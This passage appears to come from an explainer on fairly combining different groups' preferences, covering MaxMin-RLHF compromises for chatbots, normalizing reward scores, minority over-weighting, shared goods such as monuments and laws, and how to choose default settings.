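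When their wishes conflict, the method can produce the compromise that falls between groups. For the two groups of lemonade drinkers with narrow tastes, it would choose the halfway recipe, which gives everyone a liking of 0.32, even though either group's favorite has a higher average liking.

Unlike a single recipe, a chatbot can vary its answers. If it gave each group's favorite half the time, everyone's average liking would be about 0.51, which would score higher under MaxMin-RLHF than always giving the compromise. Getting what they want half the time may be better for users than never getting it, but a company that can tell the groups apart should give each group its favorite.

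A developer also needs a way to compare the groups' scores, because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. A group whose scores all happened to be ten points higher would almost never count as the worst off. One solution is to set the score of the starting model's typical answer to zero for every group and measure improvements from there. This is also a choice about fairness, because it ignores how badly the starting model already served some groups.

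Maximizing the lowest score can give very small groups too much influence. Suppose 99% of people would give answer A a nine and answer B a four, and the other 1% would give A a three and B a four. Developers following this rule would choose B, which takes five points from nearly everyone to give one point to a few. That would be reasonable if a three meant serious harm, but not if it meant mild boredom. Developers can instead set a minimum score for every group and choose the option with the highest average among those that meet it.

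### Works that have to be shared

Some works can't come in several versions because everyone has to share the same one. A town square has room for one large monument, and everyone who crosses the square sees it. People who dislike it can't exchange it for another, so the share who strongly dislike it matters more than it would for a novel. If the council holds a vote, it should include the option of leaving the square empty. Otherwise, the vote will produce a monument even if most residents would prefer none.

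A law needs a single version because it works by being the same for everyone it covers. Drivers, for example, can't each choose which side of the road to use. Different countries can still have different laws, and they do drive on different sides. Similarly, Gârbacea would let chatbot users choose style, tone and level of detail, which mostly affect only themselves, but would keep factual accuracy and protections against harm to other people the same for everyone. Subjects that involve people's values fall in between, and Gârbacea would allow personalization with safeguards for them.

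A default setting imposes one version only on people who don't change it, so the most popular setting is not always the best default. Suppose 60% of users want short answers and 40% want long ones. Most of those who want short answers are experienced users, and 80% of the short-answer group would change the setting if they had to. Only 10% of those who want long answers would. If short is the default, 36% of all users end up with answers they don't want. If long is the default, only 12% do. A company that chose the default by majority vote would leave three times as many people with the wrong setting.
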